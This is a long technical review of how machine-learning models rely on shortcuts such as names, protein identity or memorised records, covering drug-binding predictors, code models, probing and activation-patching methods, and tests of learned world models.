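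Strong models can still fail on particular variants. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists six kinds of change to competition problems, including renaming, and gives examples where frontier models became less accurate. The examples show that damaging variants exist, as the search for misleading names did in relation extraction, but they don't show how common such variants are or how much renaming contributes to the drop in accuracy.

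These results suggest that names in school mathematics problems no longer have much effect on the best models. It is unclear whether the same is true of relation extraction, because most of the evidence there comes from small models trained on at most a few thousand repeated names. A model trained for one task on such data could still learn to rely on names.

### Names in computer programs

One way to avoid arithmetic errors is to have a model write a program and let a computer run it. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared this with reasoning in words on problems with changed names and numbers. Writing a program was the least robust method, probably because newer models make few arithmetic errors anyway and a computer doesn't correct a program that mistranslates the problem.

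Whether a model should use the names programmers give to variables and functions depends on the task. Suppose a function called *average* returns the largest number in a list. For the list 2, 4, 9, it returns 9, and a model that predicts 5 has relied on the name. But if someone asks what the programmer intended, the name is good evidence that the function contains a mistake. Renaming the function should not change the model's answer about what the function returns, but may reasonably change its answer about what the function was meant to do.

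*When Names Disappear* (2025) tested how well models summarise code and predict its output after meaningful names are replaced without changing what the code does. Models that had summarised a program's purpose tended to describe it line by line once the names were replaced. The original names had provided legitimate information for this task, since a program's purpose may not be recoverable from its operations alone. But models also became worse at predicting output, which renaming doesn't affect. The paper attributes this to memorised naming patterns.

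Another explanation is that meaningful names help a model follow a long calculation. They help people in the same way: someone tracing a program whose variables are called *x1*, *x2* and *x3* will make more mistakes, even without having seen the original. Researchers could separate the two explanations by renaming variables in newly written programs, which a model can't have memorised. If performance fell as much as it does on familiar programs, that would suggest the model has difficulty following the code.

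Researchers can also keep familiar names and change what they do, which is a mechanism change. In the programming language Python, the built-in function *len* measures length and *print* displays text, and a single line of code can swap them. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, gave models programs that began with such a swap. The models tended to continue as if the names had kept their usual meanings, and some became more confident in the wrong continuation as they grew larger. A larger model may have learned the usual meaning of *len* more firmly, even though this task requires setting it aside. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that size alone removes the reliance on names.

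## Changing the chemistry while the protein stays recognisable

Swapping the meanings of *len* and *print* leaves familiar names in a program but changes what they do. Researchers can alter a protein similarly by replacing the few parts that hold a drug in place and leaving the rest intact. The protein is still easy to recognise, but the drug may no longer attach to it. When researchers made such changes, networks that predict how drugs and proteins interact often gave nearly the same predictions as before.

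Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Chemists call such a molecule a **ligand** and the pocket its binding site. Whether the ligand stays in the pocket depends on its shape and on the forces between its atoms and the amino acids (the building blocks of the protein) that line the pocket. For example, positively charged amino acids hold a negatively charged part of the ligand nearby. Drug developers want to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein, where it binds, and in what position.

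A model can be much better at predicting whether a molecule binds than where it binds. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) tested several models on both tasks. The best one, FusionDTI, scored 98.3% at ranking binding pairs above non-binding ones, where guessing gives 50%. It scored only 21.6% on a measure of whether it had located the binding site. Models that were better at one task were generally better at the other, but FusionDTI evidently didn't need to find the site to predict binding.

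### Predicting binding from the record of known pairs

Databases of laboratory results list which molecules bind to which proteins, and these records can reveal the answer without any chemistry. If a protein has *k*<sup>+</sup> recorded binding partners and *k*<sup>−</sup> recorded failures, its degree ratio is

ρ = *k*<sup>+</sup> / (*k*<sup>+</sup> + *k*<sup>−</sup>).

Suppose the training data contain 100 molecules tested on one protein, and 95 of them bind, so that ρ = 0.95. If the test data follow the same pattern, a model that recognises the protein and always predicts binding will be right about 95% of the time. The same shortcut works for a molecule that binds to nearly every protein in the database. Such extremes are common, because most proteins and molecules have either only binding records or only non-binding records.

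A 2023 paper on AI-Bind, a system for predicting binding, measured how much this shortcut could explain. DeepPurpose, a leading deep-learning program at the time, receives the molecule's structure and the protein's amino acid sequence. The paper compared it with a baseline that had only the number of binding and non-binding records for each protein and molecule. Both scored 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the structures and sequences in the training data but kept the records as they were, DeepPurpose's test score did not change, so it had apparently used the structures and sequences only as identifiers.

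Both methods still did well on new proteins paired with familiar molecules, because the molecules' records were informative by themselves. When both the proteins and the molecules were new, DeepPurpose fell to 0.61 and the baseline to 0.50. An entity-wise split for binding therefore has to hold out proteins and molecules at once to reveal the problem.

As a remedy, AI-Bind adds non-binding examples so that every protein and molecule has both binding and non-binding records. It also takes its descriptions of molecules and proteins from networks trained on much larger collections without binding data, including 19.9 million compounds. On new proteins and molecules, DeepPurpose scored 0.65 after training on the balanced data, and AI-Bind scored 0.75. However, many of the added examples are pairs that the developers assumed don't bind because the protein and molecule were at least seven links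 apart in the network of known pairs. They used the same assumption to create test examples, so the scores partly measure agreement with it.

Newer work suggests that the shortcut is still available. *MIRAGE* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that models given only the ligand or only the protein did as well as models given both. Familiar proteins also remain common in standard test sets. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) found that 93.9% of the proteins in Kiba, a popular test set, also occur in BindingDB, which developers often use for training.

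### Three ways to spoil a binding site

**Co-folding models**, of which AlphaFold 3 is the best known, predict the shape of a protein and the position of its ligand together. They learn from experimentally determined structures. Researchers usually count a predicted position as correct if its atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (Å) of their measured places. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. AlphaFold 3 meets this standard for about 81% of the complexes in one widely used benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

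Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether this accuracy depends on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They gave four models, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a chain of negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket anchor it. The researchers found 11 amino acids that touch ATP and replaced all of them in three different ways:

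- **All glycine.** Glycine is the smallest amino acid, so this removes the main contacts with ATP and leaves the pocket largely empty. ATP should bind more weakly.
- **All phenylalanine.** Phenylalanine has a bulky, water-repelling ring. Eleven of them should fill the pocket and push ATP out.
- **Dissimilar amino acids.** Each amino acid gives way to one with a very different size and polarity. For example, the small alanine becomes the bulky tryptophan, and the positively charged lysine becomes glycine. This changes the pocket's shape and removes the attraction.

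For the dissimilar replacements, they used the Miyata distance between two amino acids,

*d* = √[(Δ*p*/σ<sub>p</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (Δ*v*/σ<sub>v</sub>)<sup>2</sup>],

where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume, and the two σ terms are standard deviations that put both on the same scale.

Masters and colleagues also simulated the motion of the atoms to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in each version of the pocket.

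| Binding site of CDK2 | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 Å from its measured position |
| All glycine | 0.42 | ATP bound in the same way in all four |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | ATP entirely inside the pocket in two, shifted but still drawn to it in the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | ATP still in the pocket, with little change in position |

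The glycine result is weak evidence against the models. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, which the replacements don't remove, so it is reasonable to predict that ATP stays in the pocket. The predictions in the other two tests are much harder to defend, and several contained overlapping atoms. In these tests, the replacements didn't change which pocket the models chose, but they did affect ATP's exact position. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked part of ATP neatly against a tryptophan that the researchers had introduced.

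The complex of CDK2 and ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have reproduced a memorised structure. To check this, Masters and colleagues repeated the test with the protein MEK1 and an inhibitor, a complex absent from all the models' training data. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even with the unchanged protein. The other three models placed the inhibitor correctly in the unchanged protein and kept it in almost the same position after every replacement. They can't have memorised this structure, but they could have recognised the protein's family. MEK1 and CDK2 are both protein kinases, a large family whose members have similar pockets for ATP.

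The largest test applied the same three changes to 285 complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% had the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position when the protein was unchanged. After the changes, 42% to 52% still did, depending on the change. AlphaFold 3 therefore often, but not always, placed the ligand as if the binding site were still there. The results showed no clear difference between protein families, and the number of similar training examples did not predict which ligands would stay. One would expect a link with protein family or the number of similar examples if the model were only repeating the structures it had seen most often.

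### Objections to the test

Masters and colleagues attribute the unchanged predictions mainly to the input most of these models receive. The software first searches databases for related proteins and passes the matches to the network. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so replacing 11 leaves 96% of the sequence intact, and the search will probably return the same relatives as before. Much of the network's input therefore stays the same and serves as an identity proxy for the protein. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chai-1 made the same errors without using related sequences, as the researchers point out in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper.

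One reviewer objected that developers built these models for pairs already known to bind. The models always produce a position for the ligand, and only a lower confidence score can indicate that the position is doubtful. Another reviewer noted that confidence fell from above 90 for the original proteins to below 90 after the changes, and argued that only predictions above 90 should count. The researchers replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unchanged complexes scored above 90, although about 80% of the predictions were correct. They also found that the share of ligands that stayed in place hardly depended on confidence, so users would have had little warning from the score.

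Nobody has shown in a laboratory that the altered proteins fail to bind their ligands. The simulations support this for CDK2, but they don't cover the 285 complexes. Such drastic replacements might also stop a real protein from folding properly. The researchers checked this by predicting the altered proteins without their ligands, and in 95% of cases the overall fold remained nearly the same. But they made these predictions with AlphaFold 3, the same model whose insensitivity to such changes they were investigating.

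Two quick physics-based methods also failed to identify the spoiled sites reliably. One estimated that ATP would bind more strongly to the pocket full of phenylalanine (−236 kilojoules per mole) than to the original (−194), where lower energies mean stronger binding. The other, Smina, is a conventional **docking** program, which searches for a position where the ligand fits. It placed ATP within 2.3 Å of its original position in the phenylalanine-filled pocket. Neither method works by recognising proteins, so a method can fail this test without relying on identity. However, both started from structures that a co-folding model had predicted with ATP present, and those structures may already have left room for it.

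### Changing the ligand

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while keeping the protein unchanged. They added methyl groups one by one to glucose bound to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. Each methyl group takes up space and removes a hydrogen bond that helps hold glucose in place. In simulations, the probability of binding was 0.91 for ordinary glucose, 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three or more.

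AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved glucose out of the pocket as methyl groups were added. Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site even when every position had a methyl group. Chai-1 moved it away after the first one. The paper treats this as the expected response, but its own simulations suggest that glucose with one methyl group would usually remain bound, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early.

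In another test, the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. Adding one such group made little difference to any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 placed part of the molecule outside the pocket but left its ring inside, while the other two models hardly moved the molecule.

Some models responded to changes in the ligand, though often too little or too late. These results are more mixed than the University of Basel's announcement suggests. The announcement, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), says that changes to the ligands did not affect the models. The database search may explain why changes to the ligand sometimes had more effect than changes to the protein. It covers only the protein, so it can't mask a change in the ligand.

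### New compounds and unfamiliar proteins

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested co-folding models on compounds that were not in the models' training data in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They used 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of these, 489 were clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, placed 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%.

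AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful correlation with how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data, so it wasn't just copying the nearest known ligand. But up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoff, and all the new ligands bind in the same site, so a model that recognised Mac1 would have had enough information to choose the right pocket. AlphaFold 3 also missed large changes in the protein's shape. It reproduced none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swings open, yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the shape wrong.

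Kim and colleagues then used three other proteins for a different task, which was to distinguish real binders from molecules that had looked promising in docking but failed in the laboratory. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| Protein | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ<sub>2</sub> receptor | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | 0.464 |
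| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.765 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score is meant to estimate the accuracy of a predicted position, so its poor results here are understandable. Boltz-2 does predict binding strength, but it clearly beat docking on only one protein. Kim and colleagues caution that docking may have had an advantage because it had been used to select these molecules. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* also found that Boltz-2 did worse than docking on AmpC. Across the proteins tested in that paper, Boltz-2 did better when the true binders resembled compounds in ChEMBL, a major source of its training data.

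Ligands are harder to place in less familiar proteins. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a group of proteins that many drugs target, all from receptor families absent from the model's training data. It predicted the core of the receptors well, but its top-ranked prediction put the ligand within 2.5 Å of the right position in only 37% of cases. Some ligands bind away from the receptor's usual pocket, and the model often placed them in that pocket anyway. As with CDK2, the kind of protein seems to have influenced the predicted position more than the particular ligand did. The model's confidence was consistently low in these cases, so here it was a useful warning to users.

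The same team, which includes employees of the physics-based software company Schrödinger, repeated the test with Boltz-2, whose newer training data included 73 of the 253 complexes. Predictions improved mostly for those 73 and showed no significant difference for the other 180, so training on the exact complex evidently helped. General similarity to the training data was a poor predictor of accuracy, however, because the original model sometimes did well on unfamiliar receptors and badly on familiar ones.

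### What the mechanism change adds

Bret and colleagues tested Boltz-2 both on new compounds and under a change of mechanism. It did very well on the first test, which used molecules that other researchers had selected by docking and then checked in the laboratory. Boltz-2 separated true binders from false ones far better than the scoring methods they compared it with, and its success did not depend on obvious similarity to known compounds.

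The researchers then altered key amino acids in the binding sites, and Boltz-2 still divided the molecules into active and inactive in the same way. In some cases it did so even when they replaced the target with a different protein. A prediction that doesn't depend on the protein can't reflect how the molecule fits that protein. Boltz-2 may instead have used properties of the molecules that correlate with activity. Those properties could also predict activity in new molecules, so a high score on new molecules would not reveal that Boltz-2 was relying on them.

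The altered cases in this kind of test can be very unusual, which is its weakness. Evolution doesn't produce a kinase whose pocket consists of 11 phenylalanines, so the training data is unlikely to include one. Halving a river basin's forest cover is mild by comparison. A model trained on structures of bound complexes also has little opportunity to learn what happens when a ligand has nowhere to bind. It could therefore fail on a spoiled pocket but still represent ordinary differences between pockets correctly and be right about the small changes that drug developers usually study.

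*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a test in which researchers varied how much of a protein's sequence they changed. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins. But they chose disruptive replacements throughout, so even the 5% change is harsher than most natural mutations.

Real mutations with measured effects are a fairer test. In cancer treatment, a single changed amino acid in a kinase can make a drug stop working. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, 2026) compared Boltz-2's predictions with measurements for several such mutations. The predicted and measured changes in drug potency had a correlation of 0.72. A mutation called T315I in the kinase ABL1 makes the drug dasatinib about 2,100 times less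 potent, and Boltz-2 predicted a 63-fold loss. For ponatinib, which still works against this mutation, the measured loss was fivefold and the predicted loss was threefold. The model underestimated both losses but correctly predicted that dasatinib would lose much more potency than ponatinib.

Suenaga and Okimoto also compared Boltz-2 with a baseline that uses only each drug's average potency against other kinases. On 57 pairs of drugs and unmutated kinases, the baseline's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the measurements, while Boltz-2's had about 0.81. Unlike DeepPurpose, Boltz-2 clearly did better than a simple identity baseline, but it may have been trained on some of these measurements. Many had been public for years in databases that its developers used, and Suenaga and Okimoto could not determine which records the training data included.

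Predictions of structure look less promising. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in protein shape after single mutations. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, especially for mutations that disturbed the structure most. To find out whether the models rely on chemistry or memory, researchers would need to test them on mutations whose effects nobody had published before the models' training data ended.

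## Looking inside the network

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They can show that a prediction depends on a name or a protein family, but not which information inside the network produced it. Researchers can look for that information directly, because they can record every number the network computes and change those numbers while it runs.

### Training and scoring a probe

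To train a probe, researchers run a finished network on many inputs and save the activations from one layer as a list of numbers *h* for each input. For each input, they already know the property they want to predict, such as who is speaking, whether a word is a noun or a verb, or which goal an agent in a grid world is heading for. They fit the probe, a simple model, to predict this property from *h* without changing the network, then test it on inputs that were not used to fit it. A **linear probe** computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant for each possible answer, written together as *Ah* + *b*, and picks the answer with the highest result.

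A probe is itself a trained model, so it can take shortcuts too. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 labels. They also trained probes on a **control task**, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept that label the same in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and recalling its label. A probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

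| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was hardly better at grammar than the linear one, but much better at memorising words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations represent grammar. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to read which word is present.

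*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor model of a real language task.

### Readable but unused

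Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. Suppose a clinic's network has two internal numbers. The first, *s*, is 1 when a recording contains signs of disease and 0 otherwise. The second, *v*, is 1 for Anna's voice and −1 for Ben's. The network computes the score 2*s* − 1 and reports illness when the score is positive. Both patients have recordings from before and after a successful treatment.

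A probe that reads *v* will identify the speaker every time. But setting *v* to zero changes none of the scores, because the network gives *v* no weight. A second network could have the same two numbers but use *v* itself as the score. It therefore classifies Anna as ill and Ben as healthy in every recording. The probe is equally accurate on both networks, but setting *v* to zero changes the scores only in the second.

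Real networks usually spread information about a property over many directions in activation space. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed this kind of information from BERT in stages. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than always giving the most common answer. Then they passed the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measured how well it still predicted words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

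| Erased property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word prediction before | After erasing | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases began, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. The input in these tests also included the word BERT had to predict. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, the same erasure lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. A finding that a model does not use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

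Erasure can also remove too much. Erasing the grammatical relations between words required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 12.3%, so this result provides little evidence about grammar.

The clinic has a worse problem if Anna is ill in all her recordings and Ben is healthy in all of his. Then *s* identifies the speaker as well as *v* does, so thoroughly erasing identity removes both. The first network could no longer diagnose patients, although it never used *v*. Elazar and colleagues check for such side effects by giving the network the erased property as a separate input and retraining its final layer. If accuracy recovers, they conclude that the loss of that property explains the damage. In the clinic, accuracy would recover because the speaker's name predicts the diagnosis, so the check would not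 reveal that losing *s* caused the damage. Using recordings of patients whose condition changes would avoid this problem.

The way researchers fit a probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares read a variable accurately from directions that had little effect on the network's output. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly found directions that did affect the output, when the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by testing its effect on the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probes were informative in two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but changing the activations along a single direction had the expected selective effect only in Chameleon-7B. Removing 16 directions from BAGEL did not produce a selective effect either.

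### Copying a state from one run to another

Erasure can leave a network with activations that never occur in normal use. Copying activations from another input is often a gentler intervention. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used it to find out how a model keeps track of which fact belongs to whom. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Save the activations at every word.
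2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries, for example one in which the first country is Italy.
3. Replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", and keep all the others from the first run.
4. Ask which city Alice lives in, and then ask the same about Bob.

After such a change, the language model LLaMA-30b favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob. The activations at "Italy" must therefore contain the country and also something that links it to the first person in the text. Feng and Steinhardt call this link a **binding ID**, an abstract tag that the model attaches to both members of a pair. They propose that the model simply adds the tag to the rest of the information:

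Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *a* is the country, *k* is the number of the pair, and *b*(*k*) is the tag. Averaged over many texts, the difference between the activations at the second and first countries should leave only *b*(1) − *b*(0), because the countries themselves cancel out. The researchers estimated this difference from 500 samples. They then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags.

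Without a swap, the model answered at least 99% of questions correctly. Swapping the countries' tags reduced its accuracy to at most 3%, because it then matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping only the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

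The tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from two families, but in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

A binding ID is an identifier, and here it is part of the correct mechanism because the model has to keep each person's facts separate from everyone else's. The ID does this without any information about where people called Alice usually live. By contrast, the relation-extraction models that relied on names used them to retrieve what had been true of those names in the training data.

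Interventions can still lead to a wrong explanation when two inputs always coincide. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a program whose two inputs are always equal, though only one affects the output. An explanation that credits the other input can pass a standard formal test based on interventions, but its predictions are false when the inputs differ. A patient's identity and diagnosis coincide in the same way when each person has only one label. One reply to the post proposes stating the conditions under which such explanations hold.

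### A binding shortcut and its correction

Later work found that models bind facts to entities in several ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks. Looking up an entity by its place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. The models also matched the content of the words.

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) showed that reliance on order can be a shortcut. They trained a small transformer on texts that listed coloured shapes and then assigned an item to each shape. Given a colour, the model had to find the shape with that colour and name its item. It learned to do this perfectly with up to eight shapes, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%.

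The team then trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%, although its training examples never had more than eight shapes. To find out why, they copied activations between pairs of inputs, chosen so that the copied state should lead to one answer if the model finds an entity by its place in the list and to another if it matches the colour itself. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. After training on pictures, the model mostly matched content and continued to do so on text.

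Buzeta and colleagues explain that a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help find the answer. They also considered whether the model had merely become used to longer inputs, because a picture takes up many positions in the input. Adding meaningless filler to the texts gave the text-only model similar practice, but raised its accuracy on longer lists to only 57.5%, compared with 83.6% for filler and pictures together.

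The larger Qwen models show a similar pattern. In Qwen 3, the ratio of content matching to positional lookup was 1.82 for the text model and 2.46 for the version that also handles images. The difference was much smaller in two earlier generations. The text and image versions may differ in more than their training on images, so the small transformer gives stronger evidence about the cause.

### A taxi model without a map

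A successful probe can also give too favourable a picture of what a model will do. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The models never received a map, but nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Linear probes recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the kind of routes used in training.

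A network's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned a map. The paper illustrates this with a simplified game of Connect-4 on a board 1,000 rows high, where a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. On a score where 1 means a model always follows this rule, the models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and those trained on random walks through the streets scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. When they added random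 errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

The weakness showed in practice when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a model's chosen turns with the legal turns it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model completed 66% of its journeys legally, and with 10% replaced, it completed 6%. The random-walk model still completed 51% with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

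### Orbits and the inductive-bias probe

A model may also predict well but not use the underlying law when it learns a new task. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated series of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newton's mechanics, the next positions follow from the current state, which consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team tested whether the model used this state when it learned a new task.

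Their **inductive-bias probe** does not read activations. In its simplest form, researchers invent many small datasets in which every state has a random label, 0 or 1. They train a copy of the model further on each dataset and examine its answers to inputs that were not in the dataset. They then calculate two scores:

*R* = *P*(same answer | same state)

*D* = 1 − *P*(same answer | different states).

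A model that organises its answers by state should score high on both *R* and *D*. A model that gives the same answer to every input has a perfect *R* but a *D* of zero, much as a constant output passes every identity-swap test but fails every mechanism-change test.

In the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces, a trained transformer had *R* = 0.70 and *D* = 0.62. The same network without prior training on Othello had 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it organise new tasks by the board. Models trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the boards they produced allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models seemed to have learned just enough about the board to predict a legal move.

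For orbits, the researchers compared the transformer with a reference model that received the true state. After further training, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which by Newton's law is

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Software then searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces. It found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance at all. For the reference model, it recovered Newton's law.

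However, a model can predict an orbit without calculating forces, because a planet's path is an ellipse and the model can continue the curve. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer's design affects which solution it learns. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own randomly initialized vector. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only about 0.86, and a model with such a poor map of space can't compute distances accurately.

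The team then trained transformers on continuous coordinates. When a model received 100 past positions, probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.998 and force with about 0.9. When a model received only two, probes recovered force with 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with about 0.9. The longer history gave more accurate predictions, so the model that fits ellipses would score better on an ordinary test. But like the numbers learned for a river basin, an ellipse describes only one orbit, and only until something disturbs it. The probes show which quantities the models encode, but not whether the models use them.

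### Predicting failure from geometry

Probes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, instead measured the overall shape of a network's activations. Each image becomes a point in the space of activations, and all the images of one class form a cloud. Five quantities are related by

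*N* = *P* · *D* / [Ψ · (1 + 1/*R*<sup>2</sup>)].

Here *P* is the number of classes, *D* is the effective number of dimensions each cloud spans, and *R* is the clouds' relative spread. Ψ measures how efficiently the network has compressed the clouds, on a scale from 0 to 1. *N* is the smallest number of random dimensions that keeps the classes separable at least half the time. A small *D* makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but it may also mean the network relies on few features, such as the grass behind a cow.

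The researchers trained networks on ten classes of images until the networks all had similar accuracy. They then froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on their activations for images from other classes. Networks with low *D* and Ψ on the original images tended to do worse on the new ones, while ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on the new images.

They also tested the two markers on 20 published network designs, each with an older version and a newer, more accurate one. The task was to predict which version would do better on nine other image datasets. When both markers pointed to the same version, they were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher ordinary accuracy was right in only 37% of comparisons. But the markers were only slightly better than always choosing the older version, which would have been right in 85 of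 the same 126 comparisons, or 67%, according to the published scores.

The method is more limited than the comparison to medical biomarkers might suggest. On familiar classes with added noise or changed brightness, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. The markers also can't show which shortcut a network uses, or whether that shortcut involves identity.

### Where internal and behavioural tests disagree

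Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi model trained on random walks and found an accurate map inside it. They could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They could also read which intersection came next for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections their probe had not been trained on.

To test whether the model used this map, they changed the taxi's encoded position to another intersection, one move from the destination. The model chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8% of cases with randomly chosen intersections.

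Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's failures to errors in tracking its position on the map. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. Its training included very few long journeys that were still far from the destination. On such journeys, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. In 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test, including the 94 that failed, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The errors must therefore have arisen during the continuation.

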